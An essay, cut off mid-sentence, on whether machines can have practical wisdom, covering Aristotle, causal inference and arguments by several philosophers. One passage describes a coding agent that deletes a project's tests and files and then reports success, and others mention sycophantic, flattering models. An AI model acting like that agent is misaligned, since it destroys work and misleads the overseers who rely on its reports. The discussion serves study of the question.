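# Can machines be given practical wisdom? Knowledge of cause and effect, and the dates proposed for it

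## What practical wisdom is, and why it is linked to cause and effect

Practical wisdom is the capacity to judge well what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle, who called it *phronesis*, gave the classic account in his *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. A person with practical wisdom knows when to speak up and when to wait, which of two good things to give up, and how far to trust a rule that has worked before. Artificial wisdom is this capacity, or a working substitute for it, in a machine.

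The claim about artificial wisdom is roughly that machines are becoming intelligent, that wisdom is harder to achieve, and that wisdom is largely a matter of knowing what leads to what. The idea that capable machines still lack wisdom has academic support. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson and colleagues write that AI systems cope badly with new and unpredictable environments, that their computations are opaque, and that problems with communication and credibility hinder cooperation. They expect these problems to matter more as AI systems increasingly act in the world. Their central remedy, however, is metacognition, which is different from knowledge of causes. It means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, including knowing when one does not know.

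So the last part of the claim needs its own defence. This part, which we can call the causal reading, is the view that practical wisdom consists in knowing cause and effect, above all the consequences of one's own actions. The view is appealing because much of what people call foolishness looks like a failure to foresee results, and because one could test a machine's ability to foresee them, while wisdom in general is harder to test.

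### Aristotle's distinctions

Aristotle defines practical wisdom as a "reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods". The state is reasoned, so a lucky guess or a quick hunch does not count. It is also a capacity to act, so it directs action, unlike what he calls understanding, which is the ability to judge soundly what someone else says about a practical matter. It concerns the good life as a whole, not health or strength alone. His model of practical wisdom is the statesman Pericles. His counterexamples are the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras, who knew difficult and remarkable things but did not know what was to their own advantage.

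Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will be less able to prepare a wholesome meal than someone who simply knows that chicken is wholesome. On Aristotle's account, young people can become good mathematicians but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because becoming familiar with particulars takes years of experience.

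Several points in Aristotle's account fit the causal reading. Nobody deliberates about the past or about things he cannot change, so practical wisdom always concerns what an action might bring about. Aristotle even reports that people credit some animals with practical wisdom, those that show foresight about their own lives. In one passage he says that virtue supplies the right target and "practical wisdom makes us take the right means". The causal link is more explicit in another translation of the same chapter, in *The Intellectual Virtues*, where an objector complains that theoretical wisdom "does not ask how anything is brought about" but grants that prudence (the translator's word for phronesis) does.

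Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom from cleverness, so it cannot be equated with knowledge of cause and effect alone. Cleverness is the ability to do whatever achieves one's goal. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is mere smartness if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires this ability but is more than it. Aristotle also contrasts practical wisdom with craft. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who makes it by accident, because he could have got it right, whereas in practical wisdom a deliberate mistake is worse than an accidental one. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, since wickedness distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at.

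A modern reader may find that conclusion too strong, or suspect that it is true only by definition. But the same book makes a weaker point that doesn't assume practical wisdom requires virtue. A bad man may calculate the means correctly, get exactly what he set out to get, and find that he has got himself a great evil. To say that he deliberated badly, one need only accept that people can be wrong about ends (the results they pursue) as well as about means (the actions that bring those results about). If so, perfect knowledge of consequences is, by itself, closer to cleverness than to practical wisdom.

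Aristotle does define wisdom as knowledge of causes, but the wisdom he means is sophia, not practical wisdom. In the *Metaphysics*, he describes an ascent from sensation to memory, from memory to experience, and from experience to art, by which he means general skilled knowledge. Judging that a remedy helped Callias and Socrates when they were ill is experience. Judging that it helps everyone of a certain constitution with a certain illness is art. People think those who have the art are wiser because they know the cause, while those with only experience know just that the remedy works. Aristotle compares some manual workers to fire, which burns without knowing what it does. The ascent ends in sophia, the knowledge of first principles and causes. *The Desire to Know*, a study of the opening chapter, likewise identifies sophia as the highest form of knowledge that people desire.

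Sophia, or theoretical wisdom, is a poor guide to everyday decisions. Aristotle says people began to seek it once they had secured the necessities of life, and that they wanted it to escape ignorance, not for any practical use. He also admits that in practice experienced people often do better than those who have theory without experience, because a physician has to cure a particular person, such as Callias, and not mankind in general. Someone can know that a treatment works, and use it well, without knowing why. The causal knowledge a decision-maker needs first is therefore knowledge of what an action will do. Knowing the mechanism is secondary, though it helps when circumstances change.

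Aristotle counts the end for which a thing is done among its causes, so health is a cause of someone's going for a walk. His "knowledge of causes" therefore includes knowledge of what is good, and he ranks the science concerned with the end of each action above the others. In modern usage, health is an effect of walking, and whether it is worth the walk falls outside the study of cause and effect. Someone who restates the old definition in modern terms therefore drops the part about ends without noticing.

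The slip is easy to make in English, which uses "wisdom" for both phronesis and sophia. *Nicomachean Ethics Book VI*, a set of university notes, points out that translations can give the impression that practical and theoretical wisdom are two species of one thing. The causal reading simplifies Aristotle by defining practical wisdom in a way that resembles his account of theoretical wisdom and by leaving out the ends of action. But it keeps his insistence that a person who cannot see what his actions lead to cannot be practically wise.

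### Modern definitions that come near the causal reading

*Judgment Is the Decisive Skill* (2019), a seven-minute podcast episode by the investor Naval Ravikant, comes closest to stating the causal reading in full. Ravikant defines wisdom as "knowing the long term consequences of your actions". He treats judgment as almost the same thing, and the book version, Navalmanack's *Building Judgment*, describes it as wisdom applied to external problems. This is a working definition for careers and investing, where the goal of doing well over decades is more or less settled in advance, so foresight may be most of what separates a wise choice from a foolish one. It is less clear that the definition holds where people disagree about what they want.

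Other writers also connect wisdom with knowing why, but don't equate it with knowledge of causes. In 1987 the management scholar Milan Zeleny matched data, information, knowledge and wisdom, the four levels of a scheme that information scientists often draw as a pyramid, with know-nothing, know-what, know-how and know-why. He later split know-why, which sounds like knowledge of causes, in two. He moved "why is" (why things are as they are) down to information and kept "why do" (why one should do something) for wisdom. In the clinic example, why the patient has a fever would now be a matter of information, and why one should treat it would be a matter of wisdom. Russell Ackoff, an American organisational theorist, made a similar distinction when he gave the appreciation of "why" its own level, understanding, and described wisdom as evaluated understanding.

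Kristan Wheaton, who writes about intelligence analysis, describes wisdom by imagining two people. One is very intelligent but of average wisdom. He knows a great many facts but cannot connect them. The other is very wise but of average intelligence. She knows much less, but she sees how things connect, so she can picture second- and third-order consequences, meaning the results of the results. For example, widening a road to relieve traffic may attract more drivers. Wheaton offers this description as a guess and says he does not have a good grasp of what wisdom is. In his account, foresight results from wisdom, which is a weaker claim than saying that wisdom is only foresight.

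Jordan Arel's *Artificial Wisdom*, a series of essays on designing wise AI, gives two definitions of wisdom. The first, taken from an essay contest on automating wisdom and philosophy, is thinking and planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. The second is having good terminal goals (the things one wants for their own sake) and good sub-goals (the steps towards them). Avoiding large errors requires foresight, and one of the systems Arel proposes is a forecasting AI that would show people the likely results of their decisions. But a person can also make a large-scale error by choosing the wrong terminal goal, so the first definition covers the choice of ends as well as knowledge of cause and effect.

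The definition by errors may also be too broad. The essay *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* objects that the definition comes unhelpfully close to "good thinking" or rationality in general. It proposes intuition instead, and draws a comparison with game-playing programs. Such a program may have a policy network, which takes in a whole position at once and suggests promising moves, and a tree search, which works through what would follow from each move. The essay likens wisdom to the policy network and says the search is more like being smart or systematic.

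Defining wisdom by intuition reverses the causal reading, since the tree search is the part that traces consequences. Aristotle would partly agree with the definition. He says that experience gives older people an eye for seeing correctly, and he advises others to listen to them even when they offer no proof. But he also denies that good deliberation is skill at guessing, because guessing is quick and involves no reasoning. "My move feels right" fairly describes how some experienced people decide, but it leaves open whether the feeling reflects real effects or only habits. The definition also leaves unexplained what makes some intuitions good, and the obvious candidate is that they tend to be right about results.

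### The causal terms, through one clinic

Suppose a clinic has a drug for a dangerous infection. For years its doctors have given the drug mostly to their sickest patients and let people with mild cases recover without it. In the clinic's records, patients who took the drug recovered less often than patients who did not. The clinic now has to decide whether to give the drug to a new patient.

Severe illness made patients more likely to get the drug and less likely to recover, which could explain why the records seem to count against it. This is confounding, a misleading correlation between two things that arises from a common cause. The same totals could fit a drug that was useless, one that was harmful, or one that raised a very low chance of recovery to a low one.

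To do better, the clinic needs a causal model, which describes what influences what, and how, so that the effect of an action can be worked out. A small one might be enough to start with. Severity influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, and the drug influences recovery by an amount that the clinic wants to know. With this model, the doctors can see that they should compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill. If they had assumed instead that the drug was given out at random, they would have trusted the raw totals. They cannot tell from the totals alone which assumption is correct.

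To intervene is to set the value of something rather than observe it. If a doctor reads in an old file that a patient took the drug, she learns something about how ill that patient probably was. If she tosses a coin to decide who gets the drug, she learns nothing about anyone's illness from the result. A question with "if" in it can be about either an observation or an intervention. "If a patient has had the drug, how likely is she to recover?" is about the patients in the files. The clinic can only decide what to do by asking about the intervention, "If we give this patient the drug, how likely is she to recover?"

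A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Suppose a patient took the drug and died. Would she have lived without it? No one can observe the answer, because she cannot both take the drug and go without it. Yet the clinic will ask such questions whenever it reviews a death. Knowing the drug's average effect is not enough to answer them, because a drug that helps most people may still have killed this patient.

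All these terms help with one question, which is what the drug does. Two further questions face the clinic before it can decide well.

The clinic must also judge whether it knows enough to act. The doctors may have a good causal model but data on too few mildly ill patients who took the drug to draw conclusions about a mild case. They could wait, run a trial, call a colleague at a larger hospital, or treat now because waiting is more dangerous than being wrong. The choice is partly causal, because it depends on the effects of waiting, but it also depends on an honest estimate of how much they don't know. A clinic that misreads its records, gives the drug for a bad reason and sees the patient recover has not shown good judgement. Aristotle says that a person can reach the right result through a false step in reasoning, and he denies that this is excellence in deliberation.

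Recovery may not be what matters most to this patient. Perhaps the drug works but leaves many people confused for months, and she is eighty-six and would rather spend a short time at home with a clear mind. She could learn what her options are from a complete table of the drug's effects, but she would still have to choose between them. Someone else with the same table might take the drug without hesitation and be no less wise.

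A defender of the causal reading could reply that how the patient will feel about each result is itself a consequence, which a good enough predictor would also foresee. Arel suggests something similar when he imagines systems that learn which values and terminal goals people will find satisfying once they achieve them. The reply has some merit, because people do often misjudge what they will be glad of. But it also assumes that the patient's later satisfaction should decide the matter. She may care more about not being a burden, about a promise, or about what she wants now rather than what the drug would lead her to want. Predicting her future feelings more accurately does not settle how much weight to give them, which is a question about ends.

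So the causal reading covers what the drug does and part of the question of whether the clinic knows enough, but not whether the result is worth having. Practical wisdom therefore requires knowledge of consequences in most cases that are at all difficult, but in a case like this one that knowledge is not enough.

### Three claims about machines

"Wisdom is beyond machines" can mean that machines cannot be wise, that wisdom is harder to give them than intelligence, or that they will get it later. People switch between these claims in conversation, but each needs different evidence.

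The claim that machines cannot be wise is about what is possible. Poor test scores cannot establish it, because the next machine might do better. It needs an argument about what wisdom requires and why a machine could never have it. Its plausibility depends heavily on how wisdom is defined. If practical wisdom is knowledge of cause and effect, the claim looks weak, because a program that plays a board game by tree search already works out what its moves lead to, though in a tiny world whose rules and goal people have fixed. The claim looks stronger if practical wisdom requires a good character, as Aristotle thought, or the ability to decide what is worth pursuing.

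The claim that wisdom is harder for machines than intelligence requires some common measure. Test results might supply one, if the same machines do well at reasoning problems and badly at foreseeing effects or admitting ignorance. So might a mathematical proof that certain facts about causes cannot be learned from any number of observations, or the record of people who have tried to build wise systems and got stuck. Even then, the gap might lie in wisdom itself or in what the builders happened to train the machines to do.

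The claim that wisdom will arrive later than intelligence is an estimate of timing, so forecasts and measured rates of progress bear on it. It does not follow from wisdom being harder. A harder problem may be solved first if more people work on it, and wisdom might come soon after intelligence if intelligence turns out to supply most of what wisdom requires. Nor would a late date show that wisdom is harder, because it could be late simply through neglect. Dates also depend on definitions. A forecaster thinking of a machine that can say what the drug does may name an early year, while another thinking of a machine that can help the patient decide what she wants may name a late year or none. The two need not disagree about anything that machines can do.

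## Arguments that wisdom is impossible for machines, or harder than intelligence

People argued that machines could not be wise long before there were language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text and usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. Most argued that wisdom requires something a machine could not have, usually the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Their claims about what wisdom requires are often plausible, but the claim that machines could not have it is harder to defend. Some arguments meant to show that machine wisdom is impossible are better reasons for thinking that wisdom is harder to build than intelligence.

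### Efficiency and value

Russell Ackoff, the organisational theorist who placed understanding between knowledge and wisdom, gave an early version of this argument. He delivered his essay *From Data to Wisdom* in 1988 as a presidential address to the International Society for General Systems Research and published it in 1989, according to BIO 26's exhibition page of the same name.

His argument rests on a distinction between efficiency and effectiveness. Efficiency is how well an action serves an end. Effectiveness also depends on whether the end was worth serving, so a lender can be efficient at selling loans that its customers will regret. *Dr. Russell Ackoff*, an essay that applies his hierarchy to building design, explains that every level below wisdom serves efficiency and is in that sense free of value judgements, while wisdom is concerned only with values. Ackoff thought people could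 automate the pursuit of efficiency but not the judging of ends. He is more tentative in a remark in the encyclopedia article *Russell L. Ackoff*, where he says that seeking ideals may be what distinguishes people from anything they make, including computers.

The weak point is the premise that a machine cannot judge the worth of an end. This was natural to believe in the 1980s, because designers wrote a program's objective in advance and the program had no means of commenting on it. A language model can comment on an objective. If it is asked whether a woman of eighty-six should take a drug that may leave her confused for months, its answer will probably weigh the confusion against the extra time and include a question about what she cares about. Ackoff could answer that the model is only recombining judgements people have already made. But people also get most of their values from other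 people, so he would need to explain what a real judgement has that a recombination lacks. If the difference is that the judge feels something, or has something at stake, the argument is about feeling and needs a separate defence.

Efficiency is probably not free of values either. To calculate how efficiently a clinic treats infections, someone must first decide which results, harms and expenses to count. If they leave out the months of confusion that the drug causes, it will look better than it should. People who automate a measure of efficiency therefore also automate value judgements, often without examining them. The machine still hasn't judged anything, but its work is less neutral about ends than the argument suggests.

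### Deliberating about final goals

In 2020 Cheng-hung Tsai, a philosopher at Academia Sinica in Taipei, set out a similar worry as a formal argument. He did so in order to answer it, because he thinks that artificial wisdom is possible both in principle and in practice. The argument goes like this:

1. An agent is genuinely wise only if it can deliberate about the final goal of the domain in which it acts.
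2. An intelligent agent cannot deliberate about that goal.
3. So an intelligent agent cannot be genuinely wise.
4. An artificial wisdom system is, at its core, intelligent.
5. So an artificial wisdom system cannot be genuinely wise.

A final goal is what everything else in a domain is for, such as winning in chess or health in medicine. A chess program can work out which pieces to sacrifice to win, but it does not consider whether it should win, even against a discouraged child. The argument from such cases is that intelligence finds the right means, while wisdom also involves reasoning about which ends to pursue, so getting better at finding means does not by itself lead an agent to reason about ends.

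Tsai rejects the premise that an intelligent agent cannot deliberate about final goals. This fits the theory in his short book *Wisdom* (2022), where he argues that to be wise is to know how to live well, and that knowing how to live well is a skill. Critics object that a wise person can and should deliberate about final ends, whereas someone with a particular skill cannot, or at least doesn't have to. Tsai answers that experts can and should deliberate about the ends of their own fields. If he is right, such deliberation is an ordinary part of being good at something, and there is less reason to think that it lies beyond intelligence.

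A doctor, for example, may have to deliberate about the goal of medicine as well as about which drugs to use. Aristotle remarks that a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, but "healing" is too vague to tell a doctor what to do for the woman of eighty-six. The doctor has to work out whether health, for her, means more months of life or a clear mind in the months that remain.

A critic might say that this only fills in the details of a goal, and that real deliberation about ends would ask whether to pursue the goal at all. The distinction is fair in medicine, since a doctor can ask whether health matters more than something else the patient wants. It is less clear for life as a whole, where the final goal is living well. It is hard to see what anyone could weigh living well against, so people can only work out what it consists in. Filling in the details may therefore be all the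 deliberation about final goals that people do, and it would be unfair to demand more of a machine.

The argument also has a logical problem that doesn't depend on Tsai's theory. If "intelligent" means having intelligence and no other abilities, then perhaps an intelligent agent cannot deliberate about ends. But the argument then has to assume that artificial systems have no other abilities, which is what it was supposed to establish. If "intelligent" means having intelligence, possibly among other abilities, then people are intelligent agents too, and the argument shows that no person is wise.

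Another argument is that wisdom involves moral judgement, which requires a first-person point of view, and machines have no such point of view. Even if this is right about moral judgement, wisdom may not always depend on it. Tsai understands wisdom as concerned with well-being, and a woman deciding how to spend her last months is not obviously facing a moral question. The argument would therefore show, at most, that machines cannot make some wise judgements.

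### Wisdom without rules

Groff and Symons's 2023 book chapter, *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, gives the most detailed argument that wisdom is impossible for machines. On their reading of Aristotle, a fully virtuous person has good character and practical wisdom, plus a little cleverness to carry out decisions. Good character means reliably having the right feelings about what happens and wanting to act well. It works largely by habit, which leads to similar actions in similar circumstances. Groff and Symons grant, for the sake of argument, that machine learning could reproduce this much. A system that had learned from a large collection of praiseworthy decisions might behave well in familiar situations and in many new ones.

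They call this "nice teenager level" morality. The phrase comes from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse, who explained full virtue by asking what a morally mature adult has that nice adolescents lack. The adolescents want to do the right thing but cannot always tell what it is, while the adult can tell and also knows when to break a rule and what to do instead. Groff and Symons think that no rule could capture this ability, however long or complex. They do offer a very short rule, to do what a practically wise person would do, but it only helps someone who already knows what that is. They think a trained system has the same limitation, because its actions come from a probability distribution over its training examples or from rules that its makers gave it.

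Groff and Symons give examples of competing values. In one, a man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, then gets the chance to see a band he has wanted to see all his life. Some people would forgive him for breaking the promise, while a certain kind of adolescent would insist that a promise is a promise. Groff and Symons expect the machine to behave like the adolescent. A more serious case is allocating medical resources, where respect for the individual patient can conflict with fairness across a population. Developers could train a system to honour both principles, but it would still need a way to decide which one prevails in a given case. If they used further training examples for this, the system would then need a way to rank the lessons of those examples.

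Groff and Symons could point to a real system at the time, a chatbot called Sparrow that DeepMind described in 2022. Sparrow had learned to follow nineteen rules, but according to Groff and Symons it could not decide between them when they conflicted. Later language models answer questions in which honesty and kindness conflict, and their answers change with the details of the case. This does not make the answers wise, but it means that the argument has to hold for systems that respond to context without consulting a list of rules.

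The argument that no rule captures wisdom works less well against neural networks, because "no rule" can mean two things. It can mean that no principle people could state and follow will pick out the wise action in every situation. This is plausible, but a neural network doesn't need such a principle. It takes in a whole description at once, and a change in any detail can change what it does. "No rule" can also mean that no pattern connects situations with wise actions, not even one too complicated for anyone to state. This would exclude networks, but it is hard to believe. If a wise person would be right to break a promise in one situation and keep it in another, then presumably some difference between the situations explains why, and a system could in principle learn to respond to that difference.

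Groff and Symons have an answer to this, but it requires a good deal of metaphysics. They hold that practical wisdom is a power whose exercise, by definition, cannot be described as a regular sequence, whether fixed or probabilistic. Anyone who believes in such a power, they say, must give up the common picture of a world built out of regular sequences. Unless readers give up that picture, they have reason to ask why regularity rules out wisdom in a computer but not in a brain, since brain cells also seem to behave in regular ways. If they do give it up, they can accept the conclusion, but it then depends little on facts about machine learning and would hold however well the machines performed.

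The problem of ranking values does not depend on the metaphysics, but people face the same regress. Parents teach a child to be honest and to be kind without giving the child a master principle for ranking the two. The child meets cases where they conflict, sees what others do, makes mistakes and is corrected. If people learn to weigh values this way, a system might learn from cases in which both values are present, without a separate module to rank them. Groff and Symons say that a machine's weights would be arbitrary, but they would need to explain why a person's weights are less so. They cannot explain it by saying that the person has practical wisdom, because that is what is in dispute.

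The worry about conformism is harder to answer. A system that learns from people's judgements tends towards what is normal or probable in those judgements, and a wise person is sometimes right when nearly everyone else is wrong. Programs have surpassed their human teachers at board games by playing against themselves, but the rules of a board game determine who has won, and nothing comparable determines whose practical judgement was right. This is a serious difficulty, but it concerns what there is to learn from, and better methods could reduce it.

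Groff and Symons say their argument will not be conclusive for a Kantian or a utilitarian, neither of whom would see a need to distinguish the nice teenager from the practically wise adult. A utilitarian thinks the right act is the one with the best results overall, so she already has a master objective and only needs to predict the results and add them up. She may be wrong about ethics, but the argument that artificial wisdom is impossible depends on her being wrong.

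### Why wisdom could be harder

Wisdom could be harder to give a machine than intelligence even if it is possible. Machines improve fastest where they can practise on tasks with a clear result, such as writing a proof that can be checked or a program that can be tested. Practical decisions rarely have such clear results.

One argument that wisdom is harder to learn than intelligence is that the consequences of an event can take a long time to appear. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) retells a Taoist story about a farmer whose horse runs away. His neighbours call it a misfortune, and he says "Maybe". The horse comes back with other horses, which looks like good luck until the farmer's son breaks a leg riding one of them. Soldiers then come to conscript the young men and leave the injured son at home. A learner that scored the loss of the horse when it ran away, or when it came back, would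 have drawn the wrong lesson each time.

Philosophers have a version of this point, which Tsai calls the Feedback Objection. The objection is that wisdom cannot be a skill, because people get enough feedback to learn skills but not enough to learn wisdom. Tsai thinks it is weaker than it looks. He also points out that wisdom, like any skill, makes success reliable without guaranteeing it, so one bad result does not prove that a decision was unwise. That is true, but it also slows learning. When good decisions sometimes turn out badly and bad ones turn out well, a learner needs many results to tell them apart.

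Delayed results may even be less of a problem for machines than for people. A young doctor has to wait decades to see how her choices work out, but a machine can read case histories, biographies and the records of failed companies, which already include the long-term results. No person could read more than a small part of this material.

Such records are of limited use because situations don't repeat exactly. Groff and Symons stress this, describing practical circumstances as particular and always changing. It seems to matter more for some decisions than others. A clinic sees many elderly patients with the same infection, and what it learned from the last hundred will usually help with the next. A government responding to an entirely new technology has few cases to learn from and can easily pick a misleading one. People most want wisdom for unusual decisions like this, which have the fewest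 records to draw on.

People also disagree about the right answers. Tsai mentions philosophers who argue that wisdom is not a skill because its goal is vague or contentious. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay from a competition on automating the two, Ruthenis complains that neither is defined precisely enough to show whether a given attempt succeeded. Chang makes a similar point about measurement. Intelligence has benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, whereas wisdom has at best a collection of cases.

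When there are no right answers to train on, developers can train models on people's approval instead, but this can make the models less wise because people do not always approve of wise advice. Chang describes how models that learn from human preferences can become sycophantic, because people often reward agreement and reassurance over correction. A patient's son who has already decided that his mother must have the drug may give a high rating to a model that agrees with him.

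These arguments show that wisdom is hard to score, and therefore hard to train for directly, but not that it is hard in itself. People do not become wise by taking graded tests, and a machine could likewise acquire wisdom as a by-product of learning something else.

### Goals and intelligence

The remaining reason to think wisdom is harder than intelligence, and the one on which Chang builds his case, is that a wise agent has to question its goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean optimising within a given goal, and "wisdom" to mean questioning whether anyone should optimise that goal at all. His example is a coding agent (a language model that takes actions on a software project, sees the results and acts again) told to clean up the project's files. It deletes the tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. The project is now harder to repair, although its files look tidier.

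He then considers an objection he calls the intelligence-completeness thesis. It holds that a sufficiently intelligent agent would look far ahead, consider the people its actions affect and avoid losses it cannot reverse, because all of these matter for its success at any goal. Wisdom would then be intelligence with more computing power and better data. Chang admits that the objection is partly right, since smarter systems do on average handle such matters better. But it covers only harms that also set back the agent's own goal. A lender's system might learn not to cheat customers who will sue, though it would have no such reason to spare those who won't.

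Chang's main reply draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are logically independent. An agent could be extremely intelligent and want only to make as many paperclips as possible. This involves no contradiction and no mistake in the agent's reasoning. Chang argues that such an agent could not exist if intelligence brought wisdom with it. He concludes that builders have to install wisdom and cannot expect it to emerge as machines become more capable.

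The thesis supports a weaker conclusion than this, because it concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. A brilliant machine could have a terrible goal, but it does not follow that machines which learn from human writing will tend to have terrible goals. Chang allows that a system trained on human deliberation may acquire patterns of reasoning that look wise. Independence also does not by itself make good goals harder to install than bad ones. If goals are independent of intelligence, a machine of modest ability could have excellent goals. The difficulty must come from something else, such as the problem of saying what the good goals are or of getting training to produce them.

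Independence also fits badly with the formal argument that Tsai answers. On the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent machine may be fully able to think about its final goal. If that goal is to make paperclips, the machine could work out that its makers would be horrified by the result, and could argue well that the paperclips are not worth it, yet it might still carry on making them. A test that examines only a machine's reasoning would not detect this gap between reasoning about ends and acting on the conclusion.

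Some philosophers would deny the thesis. Groff and Symons mention the Platonist view, on which the form of the Good can compel a moral agent. People who believe that anyone who fully understood what is good would pursue it will think the brilliant paperclip maker has failed to understand something. Chang's reply will not persuade them, because he treats the thesis as settled.

Chang also appeals to experience, writing that language models are far more capable than they were three years ago yet still flatter users, make things up and use tools unsafely. This shows that greater capability has not removed these faults. To show that wisdom lags behind intelligence, he would need evidence that the faults have declined more slowly than mistakes in reasoning. Developers may also have kept rewarding flattery, in which case its persistence would reflect their training choices rather than anything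 about wisdom.

The essay *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* argues that common definitions of wisdom amount to little more than good thinking. This is a more basic problem for the whole comparison, because if wisdom is good thinking, "wisdom is harder than intelligence" compares two nearly identical things. Definitions based on foresight or avoiding large errors are open to this objection, because people already expect an intelligent planner to have foresight and be cautious. Chang's definition avoids it, because questioning a goal is different from pursuing it well. But under his definition, the comparison depends entirely on judging goals. He also does not claim that a system that met his definition would be wise in the human sense.

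### The case that wisdom is easier

According to one argument, language models are already wiser than they are intelligent, because wisdom relies more on intuition and intelligence more on search. Much of what people call wisdom is experience already condensed into habits, sayings and a sense of what usually works. An old farmer can say not to plant before a certain date without working anything out. Language models learn from an enormous store of such experience, so one would expect them to be good at intuition before they are good at search.

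Some strengths of language models fit the argument. Programmers use them as they might use an experienced colleague who knows the usual practice for every situation and is always available. But the argument was stronger when models used little computation on each answer. Many now write out long chains of reasoning before they reply, which has made them better at the kind of problem-solving that resembles search.

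Rules drawn from experience can also be right without any knowledge of causes. In Fiji, taboos discourage pregnant women from eating shark. The meat contains chemicals that raise the risk of birth defects, but the people who developed the taboo did not know this. A machine that had learned the taboo would give good advice without any knowledge of why it works.

The example also shows the limits of such advice. People can safely copy a practice they do not understand if those who developed it had similar goals and lived in similar conditions. The taboo is useful to a Fijian mother because earlier Fijian mothers also wanted healthy children and fished the same waters. A language model learns from people whose goals and conditions varied widely. To tell which practice fits the person now asking, it needs either some understanding of why the practice works or a very good ability to recognize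 similar cases. If the decision is new, no existing practice may fit. Searching for a new plan is difficult, because the number of possible plans grows very quickly with each further step, and planners need experience to know which ones to ignore.

Another argument for wisdom coming first compares it with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. A machine that advised patients wisely about treatment would not have to prove theorems, design bridges or write novels. If wisdom can be limited to one area of life, then building a limited artificial wisdom looks like the smaller task. The reference to the final goal of a domain in the formal argument that Tsai answers suggests that wisdom can be limited in this way. Aristotle would object that practical wisdom concerns living well as a whole, and the woman's decision partly supports him.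 She is choosing between treatment and time at home, and an adviser who understood only infections could give her only limited help. But an adviser can understand a good deal about old age and families without being able to do most mental work.

Ruthenis is also optimistic. He defines wisdom, roughly, as the ability to predict the real-world effects of one's ways of thinking. Someone who notices that he always trusts confident people, and foresees where this will lead, is wise in this sense. Ruthenis argues that human-level AIs would have this ability. This is reasonable to expect under his definition, because an agent that could not foresee the effects of its own habits of thought would struggle with much else that people do.

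### If wisdom is knowledge of consequences

Ruthenis's definition is close to the causal reading, which helps explain his optimism, because most of the arguments for impossibility fail on that reading. What an action will bring about is a question of efficiency, and efficiency is the part Ackoff thinks people can automate. A reader who defines wisdom as knowledge of consequences should therefore conclude from Ackoff's own argument that machines can have it. The formal argument loses its first premise, since an agent can know what its actions lead to without ever deliberating about a final goal.

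Groff and Symons's point about ranking values no longer applies, but part of their argument remains, because it is also difficult to foresee how a particular person will take a painful truth. In discussing whether to tell a kind lie, they say that a wise person considers the immediate effects on those involved and the effects over time on trust in a wider group. Both require predictions, and their argument does not show that a machine could not make them.

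If wisdom is knowledge of cause and effect, the orthogonality thesis is irrelevant, since such knowledge is compatible with any goal. A paperclip maker that foresaw everything its factories would do to the world would count as very wise, though Aristotle would call it merely clever. Chang's coding agent is a less clear case. It may not have foreseen that deleting the tests would make the project harder to repair, in which case it lacked causal knowledge. Or it may have foreseen the damage but had a goal that gave it no weight. The two problems need different remedies, but it is impossible to tell from the deleted files alone which one occurred.

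The arguments that wisdom is harder than intelligence hold up better than the arguments that it is impossible for machines. If practical wisdom is knowledge of cause and effect, doubts about which goals are worth having no longer apply. Most of the disagreement about right answers also disappears, because people who want different things can still agree on whether a patient recovered. But outcomes can still take a long time to appear, situations may not repeat, and nobody can ever observe what would have happened under a different choice.

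## What mathematics says about learning cause and effect

Mathematicians have worked out a good deal about the kinds of information from which a machine could learn the effects of its actions. Their best-known result is that records of what happened, however many there are, almost never determine what an action would do. Later results are more encouraging, mostly because learning systems are seldom limited to such records.

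### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, did much of the work that turned causal questions into mathematics. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts these questions into three levels, often pictured as the rungs of a ladder: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). What a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom is a question of association. Whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache is a question about an intervention. Whether it was the aspirin that cured the headache is a counterfactual question. Pearl's main claim about the levels is that nobody can answer a question at one level using only information from a lower level.

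He marks the difference between seeing and doing with a new symbol, the do-operator. P(recovery | drug) is the probability that a patient recovers, given that she is one of the people who took the drug. P(recovery | do(drug)) is the probability that she recovers if someone steps in and gives it to her. The do-operator has an exact meaning inside a causal model, which contains a mechanism for each thing it describes. In the clinic, severity and the doctors' habits determine who gets the drug, while severity, the drug and luck determine who recovers. To work out the effect of do(drug), one replaces the mechanism that determines who gets the drug with "she gets the drug" and leaves every other mechanism alone. This assumes that the intervention doesn't change the other mechanisms. If treating everyone left too few nurses on the ward, patients would no longer recover as they did before, and the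 calculation would be wrong.

*"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review on a Columbia University statistics blog, praises Pearl's separation of qualitative from quantitative modelling but doubts that the do-operator makes sense as a general construct. A plausible reason for this doubt is that "setting" a patient's severity to mild could mean curing her early, sedating her or moving her to a better hospital, and these would have different effects. Giving a drug is a definite act, so the doubt matters less for a clinic that only wants to know whether to give one.

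### The clinic's figures

Suppose that half of the clinic's patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and that its records show the following.

| | Share who got the drug | Recovered without it | Recovered with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Mild cases | 20% | 80% | 90% |

The drug seems to help both severe and mild patients, but the overall recovery rate is lower among those who take it. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are severe and 500 are mild. The drug is given to 400 of the severe patients and 100 of the mild ones. Among the 500 treated patients, 200 severe and 90 mild ones recover, or 58%. Among the 500 untreated patients, 30 severe and 320 mild ones recover, or 70%. A doctor who read only the totals would conclude that the drug lowers the chance of recovery by 12 percentage points.

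The totals mislead because the treated group is mostly severe and the untreated group is mostly mild. The adjustment formula corrects for this by giving each level of severity the weight it has among all patients:

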